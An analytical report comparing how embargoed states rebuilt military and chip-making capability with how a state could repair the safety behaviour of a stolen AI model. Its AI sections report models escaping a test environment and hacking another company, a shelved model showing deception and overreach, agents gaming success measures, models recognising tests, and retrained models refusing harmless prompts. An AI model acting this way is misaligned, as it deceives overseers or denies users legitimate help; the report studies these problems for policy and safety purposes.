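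The turbine probably caused only part of the delay. The first ship of the class had Ukrainian turbines, so the cut-off did not leave it without engines. Yet Russia laid it down in early 2006 and had not delivered it by the end of 2016, according to Navy Recognition (2017). Russian yards build ships from unusually small steel sheets, which adds 50 to 60 per cent to the workload, and about 70 per cent of their equipment was obsolete in 2013, according to RUSI's *The Death of Gorshkov's Navy*.

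Russian accounts probably exaggerate how little Saturn had to start with. An expert quoted by TASS said it had to develop the engines "from scratch", but Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers had built the second frigate's power plant together, according to Army Recognition's *Saturn starts making all-Russian propulsion plants*. Ukraine's navy, by contrast, understates what Russia achieved. Its spokesman claimed that Russia had to sell a series of frigates to India because it lacked Ukrainian engines, and that Russia's attempts to make its own had failed (UNN's *Russia failed to complete new frigates without Ukrainian engines*). The shortage may well have led to the sale, but the *Golovko* shows that Russia did not fail altogether.

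### China's chip factories

The American rules of October 2022 restricted what US citizens and residents could do at advanced chip plants in China. Two American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, withdrew engineers who supported equipment at Chinese customers, including the memory maker YMTC, according to the South China Morning Post. A third, Applied Materials, also began or prepared to withdraw staff from YMTC, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop servicing Chinese customers (AJOT's *Chip industry braces for 'heavy blow' from China export curbs*). Nobody outside YMTC seemed to know whether its own engineers could maintain the machines. If they could not, YMTC would eventually have to reduce or stop production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

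YMTC kept going, and by 2026 it was starting its largest expansion, partly because foreign support never ended completely. The three big American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. ASML can still maintain its machines there, but it is not allowed to make them more precise or raise their output by more than 1 per cent, according to Fudzilla.

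Chinese companies have replaced some of the missing support themselves. The clearest example is the electrostatic chuck, which holds a silicon wafer in place during processing. GDN Online reported in December 2025 that Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, had developed chucks to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service after further restrictions in 2023. An industry executive said that some factories were also using consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

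Chinese factories have also upgraded foreign machines without the maker's help. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light, and the most advanced type China can buy uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Factories bought wafer stages, optical parts and sensors for their older ASML machines, and outside engineers installed them (Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*). The limits on ASML's own work were supposed to prevent such upgrades. It took the factories at most three years to get around them, though they had foreign parts and ASML still maintained the machines.

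Replacing the machines themselves is harder. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing a Chinese immersion DUV machine, which prints finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, cited a plan to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Her source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. A related company, Yuliangsheng, expected to make 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Two people familiar with its machine said it used lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such lenses only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market. The investment bank UBS judged Chinese lithography to be roughly where ASML was in 2004.

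China has moved furthest from repairing foreign machines to building its own in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips. No customer in China has received an EUV machine from ASML. A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). They used parts from older ASML machines and the second-hand market. Cameras filmed about 100 recent graduates at their desks as they took components apart and reassembled them. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

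ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chip production. China could be much quicker, because it knows the design works and has hired people who built it. But its targets are for the first working chips, a much lower standard than commercial production.

China may soon lose the ASML maintenance that has so far made its domestic repairs easier. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop ASML from supplying machines to Chinese chipmakers or maintaining the ones they already own. The company could lose as much as $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress about the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

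### What explains the differences in speed?

| State | Warning time | Earlier licensed or joint production | Skilled staff | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14 years | Jet trainer; fighter assembly | Kept, but too few engineers | Israel; French firms for a time |
| Iran | Months at most | Little beyond repair | Lost American technicians and purged officers | Little for American aircraft |
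| Israel | Weeks at most | Jet trainer | Kept | American engine; perhaps French parts |
| Russia | Months at most | Part of one power plant | Kept | None found |
| China | About 4 years | Its own older lithography machines | Kept, and hired ASML veterans | Foreign toolmakers, within limits |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of this many factors, especially when several occur together. Iran had the least favourable entry in almost every column and took the longest to field an upgrade, which fits nearly any theory. Comparing particular pairs of cases is more useful.

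Advance notice of an embargo seems to have had little effect on the speed of upgrades. South Africa had 14 years' notice and took nine years to field the Cheetah, while Israel had almost none and took eight to field the Kfir. Notice did allow South Africa to build up stocks, which gave it more time to develop upgrades. China has also built up stocks. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, cites a claim that 270 of the 343 machines are ASML models able to make fairly advanced chips. YMTC and another memory maker reportedly hold enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

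A willing partner probably mattered more. The Kfir used an American engine and the Cheetah used mostly Israeli electronics. In both cases the partner supplied what the state was worst at making. Iran had no comparable partner for its American fighters. Russia replaced its turbines without a known partner, but its task was narrower and it already had a large engine industry.

Partners and money help a state acquire tacit knowledge. According to Reuters, the reverse-engineering behind China's EUV prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, while Atlas had offered Israeli engineers about $84,000 a year in the late 1980s. The latest phase of China's main chip investment fund alone has $49 billion, more than thirty times the Cheetah's reported cost, without adjusting for inflation.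 Yet China's leading DUV machine still used German lenses in September 2026.

The best evidence about complexity comes from within South Africa, where one corporation worked on many weapons under the same government and embargo. The CIA's 1990 paper gives dates for the start of development and of production:

- Valkiri rocket launcher: 1977 to 1981, 4 years
- G-5 howitzer: 1976 to 1982, 6 years
- Kukri air-to-air missile: 1971 to 1982, 11 years

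The Carver fighter, which South Africa began in the 1980s, never reached production. The order of these projects is what one would expect if complexity is a major cause of delay. The comparison is imperfect because the howitzer used a foreign design and the missile project began when the industry was less experienced, but it holds more other factors constant than any comparison between countries can.

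### Do embargoes build industries?

One view is that an embargo creates an industry by giving local firms customers who would otherwise buy abroad. A former Naura employee told Reuters that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice. A new machine spoils more chips than an established one while its makers are still improving it, so a factory that can buy the established one has little reason to accept the losses. The Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan argues that restrictions could therefore speed up China's progress.

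The opposing view is that embargoes mainly raise costs and cause delays. Three people familiar with China's programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed its progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. In 1990 the CIA expected isolation to add to the already high price of South African weapons. Krause was similarly pessimistic about smaller arms producers in general.

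Chinese data only partly fit the first view. Chinese-made machines rose from 25 per cent of the chip equipment used in the country in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to industry association figures reported in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). But the government requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms, even where foreign machines are still available. Some of the growth therefore comes from Chinese policy rather than directly from the American controls, though Beijing might not have imposed the rule without those controls.

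Orders for lithography equipment also suggest that the industry still mostly supplies parts. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, while one of ASML's EUV machines costs around $250 million, so few of the orders can have been for complete advanced machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes an executive who supplies major Chinese chipmakers as calling local lithography tools "still a blank spot".

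South Africa's arms imports fell much faster as a share of its weapons spending in the 1970s than in the 1980s, and the rapid growth of its arms output ended around 1980. Most of the growth seems to have come before the mandatory embargo of 1977, so the earlier voluntary embargo, the fear of a stricter one and the wars on the country's borders probably did more to build the industry.

The two views also rest on different measures of success. An embargo can enlarge an arms industry and still leave the armed forces worse off, because the industry grows by making, at high cost, weapons the state would otherwise have bought sooner. South Africa employed far more people in arms production in 1989 than in 1960, yet its air force could not match Angola's MiG-23s. When South Africa could buy abroad again, it ordered foreign fighters and warships, and its arms industry shrank.

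The evidence of cost and delay is therefore stronger for the most advanced equipment. Building a local industry is easier to justify for parts, repairs, ammunition and simpler weapons, where even an inferior product is useful and the maker can improve with practice. China's industry could outlast the restrictions, unlike South Africa's, because its civilian market is much larger. But one executive said Chinese chipmakers will keep buying foreign equipment while they can, so local manufacturers still have to show that their machines can compete.

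### Hidden failures and early announcements

The dates in these cases come mostly from projects that succeeded, which makes recovery look faster than it is. Failures become public only under special conditions. South Africa's became known after apartheid ended and former participants could talk. American intelligence papers that the CIA later released describe Iran's failed attempt to make engine parts for its F-4s. Nobody has published comparable records of Iran's work since 1988 or of China's current projects.

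Chinese engineers who were studying an ASML machine in order to copy it reportedly damaged it and had to ask ASML for help. TrendForce (2025) repeated this account from *The National Interest*, which relied on unnamed sources. The story is plausible, since taking a machine apart is risky without its maker's manuals, but the evidence is thin and nobody has confirmed it.

Leaving out unfinished projects would badly bias the estimate toward short recovery times. Iran's effort to produce its own fighter should count as "more than 47 years". South Africa cancelled its Carver fighter 13 years after the mandatory embargo began, which shows only that 13 years were not enough.

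Governments also announce success early. In April 2017 the head of Russia's state engine company told President Putin that "the problem of dependence on Ukrainian engines" had been resolved, according to Forecast International's *Russia to Begin Producing Naval Engines* (2017). A deputy prime minister again declared the problem solved in 2018. The first frigate with Russian turbines did not join the navy until December 2023. An analyst who trusted the first announcement would have recorded a recovery time of three years instead of more than nine.

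Outsiders can make the opposite mistake when a state keeps its work secret. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The reports of mass production came a month later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The forecast may still prove right, because five untested machines a year are not commercial scale. But anyone who read it as a forecast of the first production machine would have been wrong by almost a decade.

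Measuring the time from the cut-off to regular use by the armed forces or a factory avoids some of these errors. However, this method takes longer to produce a result, and China's DUV machine would not have a date yet.

### Rough ranges for repair, upgrade and original design

Restoring **repair** work took anywhere from almost no time to about nine years. Israel could probably overhaul its aircraft before the embargo, and YMTC kept its factory running after foreign engineers left. Iran needed until the later 1980s to spread depot-level work to its air bases, though it never stopped repairing aircraft. A state that keeps its mechanics, tools and stock of parts should expect to do most routine repairs immediately, but it may still be unable to do the hardest ones many years later.

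**Upgrades** took from three to about twenty years. China took three years, but it was modifying machines that ASML was still maintaining. The Kfir and the Cheetah took eight or nine years, which is a better guide for a state that has a foreign partner and needs to rebuild a whole fighter. Iran, without a partner, took between 11 and 20 years to produce a handful of modified F-5s.

The time needed to develop **original designs** varies the most. South Africa needed 4 to 11 years to develop simpler weapons, often from foreign models. Russia took nine years to get a replacement turbine into naval service. None of the three states that lost support for their fighters fielded a fighter of its own design, although Israel worked toward one for 20 years after its embargo and Iran has had 47 years.

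These ranges are weak evidence of how long the next state will take. Only four of the five states have a dated upgrade, and even if the next state's time came from the same distribution, it would have a 40 per cent chance of falling outside their range. The fighter record is even weaker evidence. If each embargoed state had a 63 per cent chance of eventually fielding its own fighter, three failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

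All five states also had a sizeable industry or the money to build one, and all attracted enough foreign attention to leave a record. A poorer state that lost its supplier and let its aircraft deteriorate would be much less likely to appear in a study like this, so the typical recovery is probably slower than these five suggest.

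## Can a team that did not train an AI model repair its safety behaviour?

Several teams have made AI models refuse harmful requests more often without the developer's help, in one case with 45 minutes of training. They worked on openly released models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results are the closest public evidence of what a state that stole a model could do, since it would also have the weights but not the developer's staff. There is good evidence that such teams can repair faults that existing tests can measure, but little evidence that they can repair others.

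### How safety training changes the weights

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, and its weights determine how probable each choice is. In supervised fine-tuning, a common form of safety training, a team collects requests paired with the answers it wants, such as a dangerous request and a refusal. Software then calculates a loss for each pair:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

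Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first word of the wanted answer, p₂ is the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. The loss is high if the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. The software works out how the loss responds to each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

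The learning rate, a small number such as 0.00001, limits how much each step disrupts what the model already does well. After enough steps, the model also tends to refuse similar requests that were not in the examples.

Other methods include preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a scorer rates highly. Teams often penalise the model for drifting too far from the original model's predictions, which helps to protect its other abilities.

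None of these methods requires the developer's help. A team needs the weights, training software, suitable examples and enough computing power. It does not have to know which weights control refusals, whereas engineers copying an engine part must work out its alloy and heat treatment. The same access also lets an owner weaken a model's protections, as the Chinese company DeepSeek warned in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the open model used in most of the experiments.

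DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024. It said R1 was much safer when combined with a separate risk-control system. Someone who stole the weights would not get that system. When researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 itself, all 50 succeeded.

### Two repairs of small models

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) retrained five smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' open models on R1's answers. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. R1 wrote a reasoned answer to each, following a written safety policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then graded the answers. The team kept the 2,368 with perfect marks and selected a varied set of 1,000 from them.

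The team trained on the 1,000 examples five times in batches of 128, making about 40 updates to the weights. For the model with 8 billion weights, this took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or six GPU-hours. Preparing the examples must have taken much longer.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained models of the same five sizes on 15,000 examples, 10,000 with openly harmful requests and 5,000 with disguised ones. R1 wrote the answers to these requests too, with an instruction to refuse if it noticed a clear risk. The team used Nvidia A800 GPUs but did not report how many hours they ran.

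The table shows scores before and after retraining, in per cent. The harmless prompts in the fourth column are ones that merely sound dangerous.

| Weights | STAR-1: safe answers | STAR-1: reasoning | RealSafe-R1: harmless prompts fully answered | RealSafe-R1: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 78.4 → 18.4 | 37.6 → 37.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 90.0 → 9.6 | 55.7 → 56.0 |
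| 8 billion | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 90.8 → 56.8 | 54.1 → 55.1 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 94.0 → 74.8 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 94.0 → 79.2 | 69.7 → 70.3 |

STAR-1 raised the share of safe answers by 40 percentage points on average and lowered reasoning scores by about one point. RealSafe-R1 also made its models much safer. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the largest model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 for plain harmful requests, and from 0.73 to 0.27 and from 0.61 to 0.10 for two kinds of disguised request.

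The drawback of RealSafe-R1 appears only in its responses to harmless prompts. The paper describes "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", but the 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 8 per cent of these prompts outright to refusing 89 per cent. Its general ability score did not fall, because the ability tests covered mathematics, science, coding and factual questions, which seldom sound dangerous. A team that checked only those tests would have concluded that the repair had no drawback.

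STAR-1 also caused needless refusals. Adding 915 harmless examples to the training data for two of its models raised the share of harmless prompts they did not refuse from 69 to 78 per cent, but lowered the share of safe answers from 94 to 90 per cent.

The two projects' safety scores are not comparable. Both teams tested the same 32-billion model before retraining it, using harmful prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found 80 per cent of its answers safe, while Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that it fully complied with 50 per cent of the prompts. The teams chose different prompts and judged the answers differently, so a figure such as "90 per cent safe" means little without details of how the model was tested.

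The choice of examples seems to matter more than their number. STAR-1's 1,000 examples beat an older set of 40,000 by about 21 points on the two smallest models. Zhang, Loye and colleagues, in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that training directly on R1's safe answers did not significantly improve safety. A state that stole a model might therefore fail at first with a crude version of the method, but the STAR-1 paper sets out its own version, including the policies and grading instructions.

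Both teams also used a stronger model, R1, to write their examples, much as South Africa's Atlas had help from Israel. A thief could use the stolen model or an open one to write such examples.

### Repairs of the full-size model

At least three outside teams retrained the full-size R1, which has 671 billion weights. The first, at the telecoms company China Unicom, retrained R1 and its six smaller relatives with about 50,000 examples. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek published its paper on R1. By comparison, the fastest upgrade by an embargoed state took about three years.

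The gains were smaller than in the other two projects. Averaged over the seven models, refusals of risky questions rose from 60.5 to 68.9 per cent, and harmful answers fell from 2.8 to 1.3 per cent. (The text of the paper gives the rise in refusals as 18.39 points, but its table shows 8.39.) The full-size model improved more than the average, refusing 13.4 points more often, and lost at most 1.8 points on the mathematics and science tests. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points across the seven models.

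Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. According to the project's public description, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the team wrote examples in Chinese and English, used them for supervised training, and then applied reinforcement learning. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips for the training and that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the work. Neither account gives the training time, so the amount of computing is unknown. Running the finished model takes at least eight servers.

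Huawei reported that the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful requests but only 40 per cent successful when the requests were disguised. It put overall success at 83 per cent and the loss of ability at under 1 per cent. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, undisguised requests received about 72 per cent of the weight. A determined attacker would mostly use disguised requests, so the 40 per cent figure is more useful than the overall one.

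Huawei also said that its model beat several others, including the original R1, by 8 to 15 per cent on the same tests. If these are percentage points, R1 had already scored between 68 and 75 per cent, so the retraining accounts for only a small part of the new model's 83 per cent.

Microsoft made the third full-size version. According to *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's public description, the company trained R1 on 110,000 examples about safety and refusals and about 350,000 more in several languages on topics where R1 was reportedly biased. The new model matched R1 in general ability and produced less harmful content in a test of 320 requests. Microsoft still advised users to add content filters and monitor the model's use.

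### Safety is different from obedience to the new owner

Huawei and Microsoft started from the same R1 weights and moved the model in opposite political directions, but both described their versions as safer. Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release, and Huawei counted refusals to discuss politically sensitive subjects as successes. Microsoft set out to make R1 answer questions that the original model had blocked, many of them about Chinese politics. Its version answered 99.3 per cent of about 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages.

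The same kind of training can teach a model to refuse questions about explosives or about a banned political movement. A safety score can therefore rise because the model has become less dangerous, more obedient to its owner, or both. Huawei's "nearly 100%" figure combined toxic speech, incitement to crime and sensitive politics. In China Unicom's test, the full-size R1's largest improvement, 72 points, was in recognising content that incited separatism. Some of that content may call for violence, but a government can also label peaceful speech as incitement to separatism.

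In this section, repaired safety behaviour means that a model is honest, does not help people cause serious harm, and stays within the limits its operators set. A state that stole a model would want some of this for its own benefit, because it would not want a model that deceives its operators, invents facts or follows instructions hidden in a document it is reading. But it might want the model to help its intelligence service break into foreign computers. The state could therefore make every repair it wants and still have a model that is more dangerous to everyone else than the original.

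### AI agents as repair crews

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to repair a model's safety behaviour. The study came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the published research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and compared results with one another. Each trial used one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

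The researchers scored each method on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40 to 70 per cent on a test would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

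| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
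| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

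The best methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and says the methods "largely" preserved general ability, which is a fairer description.

Sycophancy is harder to repair than missing refusals. When the researchers restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the method behind STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, the best result closed only 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 26 per cent without the restriction. They ran each version once, on one small model, so the exact difference is uncertain.

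The agents also worked on larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Each run used twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, for seven days. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with six GPU-hours for the 8-billion-weight STAR-1 model, so finding a new repair can evidently take far more computing than applying a known one. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger.

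Those gains are modest, partly because the researchers rejected methods that made the models refuse harmless requests more often. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method closed only 9 per cent of the gap for help with harmful acts, probably the category outsiders would worry about most if a state stole a model. A rejected method closed 43 per cent, and a state that didn't mind a less helpful model could have used it.

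The experiment closest to the case of a stolen frontier model used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent.

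The agent's result is impressive, but it worked inside Anthropic with the company's tests and equipment. A thief would lack these, but might start from a better position because a finished model would still carry the effects of the developer's full training. The thief would need to make further repairs only if new faults appeared or if its own changes to the model damaged that training.

### How far do agents reduce the need for experts?

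AI agents can already do much of the work of proposing and testing repairs. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, allowing each researcher up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

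The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. The study paid its experts $150 an hour, so an idea that took one expert eight hours cost $1,200. Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, put the full cost, including training, at about $22 per agent-hour. Its agents took a total of 800 hours and $18,000 to recover 97 per cent of the performance that a model lost when it learned from imperfect labels.

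Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the humans. The experts could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better than these 28 experts.

More importantly, people had already done the part that requires the most judgement. They chose the ten failures, selected and checked the tests, limited how much ability the model could lose and decided what counted as cheating. The agents cannot improve a repair without a test to measure it. They therefore reduce the need for people who try out repairs much more than the need for people who can recognise a new fault and work out how to measure it.

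Someone also has to check the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model and hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. But *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by a team at Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well and still missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the measure of success.

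If the model a state stole were also the most capable one it had for research, the state would also have to rely on a possibly faulty model to find and repair its own faults. Using a weaker model that the state trusted more, as with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, could reduce this risk, but the weaker model might miss more faults.

### What a good test score leaves open

A model that scores perfectly on a safety test can still fail many times in use. Three of the STAR-1 models gave safe answers to all 313 prompts in one test. By a standard statistical rule, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 313, or about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would fail nearly 10,000 times. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, but people who want dangerous help will look for different ones.

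A repair can also raise a model's score on one test without fixing the underlying fault. When agents tried to improve a model's score on a single test of prompt injection, they closed 71 per cent of the gap. On three other tests of the same fault, the repair closed 69 per cent of the gap on one, closed 2 per cent on another and widened it by 12 per cent on the third. In a larger trial with disguised harmful requests, three teams of agents each improved scores on the test they worked on, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero.

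Using several tests helped, but only up to a point. The researchers used an audit to compare methods for reducing deception, in which another AI model held longer conversations with the repaired one. On a scale where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, the method that ranked first on the tests scored 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4. The top method had much higher test results than the middle one, but apparently made the model no more honest, at least as far as 100 conversations could detect.

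A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. For the larger models, including Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that made this more likely. A judge rated each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 for a model that said unprompted that it was being tested and explained how it knew. Before training, the two open models averaged almost exactly 1. That is mildly reassuring, but the rating depends on what a model writes, so one that recognised the test and did not mention it would also score 1. A stolen frontier model would be more capable than either open model, and so probably better at telling a test from real use.

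Most of the tests are also short exchanges, but states would probably want a stolen model to work on long tasks with little supervision. Some faults may appear only after days of such work, which would make them slow and expensive to reproduce. Other faults have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that when research is hard for people to judge, these gaps could add up to a "catastrophically misleading" case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues accept that concern but argue that their own task is safer to automate, because tests fixed in advance decide whether a repair works. Both positions are reasonable, and a state that stole a model would need both kinds of work.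 It could automate repairs of known faults fairly safely, but their success would not show that no serious fault remained.

It is also unclear how long the repairs last. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A state that stole a model would probably want to train it further for its own purposes, so it might have to repeat the tests, and perhaps the repairs, after every major change.

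## How quickly could a state rebuild safety support for a stolen AI model?

A state with leading AI laboratories could probably put basic safeguards around a stolen model within a few months. Building a team that can find faults nobody has described before would take much longer, perhaps years, and a state without such laboratories might never manage it. These estimates are indirect because no state has been observed doing this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, so the lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring.

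### What a developer maintains around a model

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now manages such risks. OpenAI says it keeps models in sealed computing environments during research. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and monitors their behaviour closely. It adds protections against misuse when outsiders get access, and it investigates and discloses incidents.

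The table lists the main kinds of support and where a state thief could get each one.

| Support | Would it come with the weights? | Could the thief copy it from publications? | What would remain to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of past safety training | Yes | Not needed | Repairs, if the thief's own training damages them |
| Training records | No | In outline only | Tests of what the model learned |
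| Internal tests | No | Public tests, but not private ones | Tests for the thief's own uses |
| Filters | No | Methods and some open filter models | Filters for the thief's own rules |
| Monitoring | No | The general design | The system, and people to answer its alerts |
| Incident reports | No | Those the developer publishes | Reports on the thief's own incidents |
| Specialist staff and outside assessors | No | No | Teams, by hiring or training |
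| Successor models | No | No | A new model, or another theft |

The second column assumes that the thief took only the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on attackers' motives, Banerjee argues that such a thief would learn the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. He adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's other secrets too.

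In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, examined what it would take to protect model weights. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that the know-how behind the weights is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Experts consulted for the follow-up thought that even unskilled attackers could often exploit human sources. A spy could therefore copy many of the training records, but would find it much harder to steal the judgement of the people who wrote them.

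Developers also publish some of their safety support. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and its older Preparedness Framework describe how the company manages the most serious risks, and a thief can read both for free. Such guidance becomes outdated quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI wrote most of the original Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and now, less than three years later, considers it obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

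A thief would be better off than an embargoed air force in one respect, because AI developers publish some of their fault warnings. But these warnings appear late and leave out details that would help attackers, and a developer that knew of a theft might publish less. The warnings would also become less relevant to the stolen model as the developer moved on to newer ones.

Outside assessors would be harder to replace, because a state could hardly invite them to examine a stolen model without admitting the theft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

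The thief would have even less to work with if it stole an unreleased model. Banerjee thinks such a model could be well worth stealing, because it might speed up the thief's own AI research before rivals had access to anything similar. But the developer may not have finished its safety training, or may have found serious faults. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. A state that had copied the weights a week earlier would have had a model its developer judged unfit for release, and might have learned of that judgment from news reports.

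### Which embargo findings carry over?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished product, or "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. Stolen weapon designs still have to be built. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the designs but had to manufacture its own similar aircraft, according to a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. However, a state that stole a frontier model would have learned nothing from making it, whereas South Africa's Atlas learned about the Mirage by assembling it.

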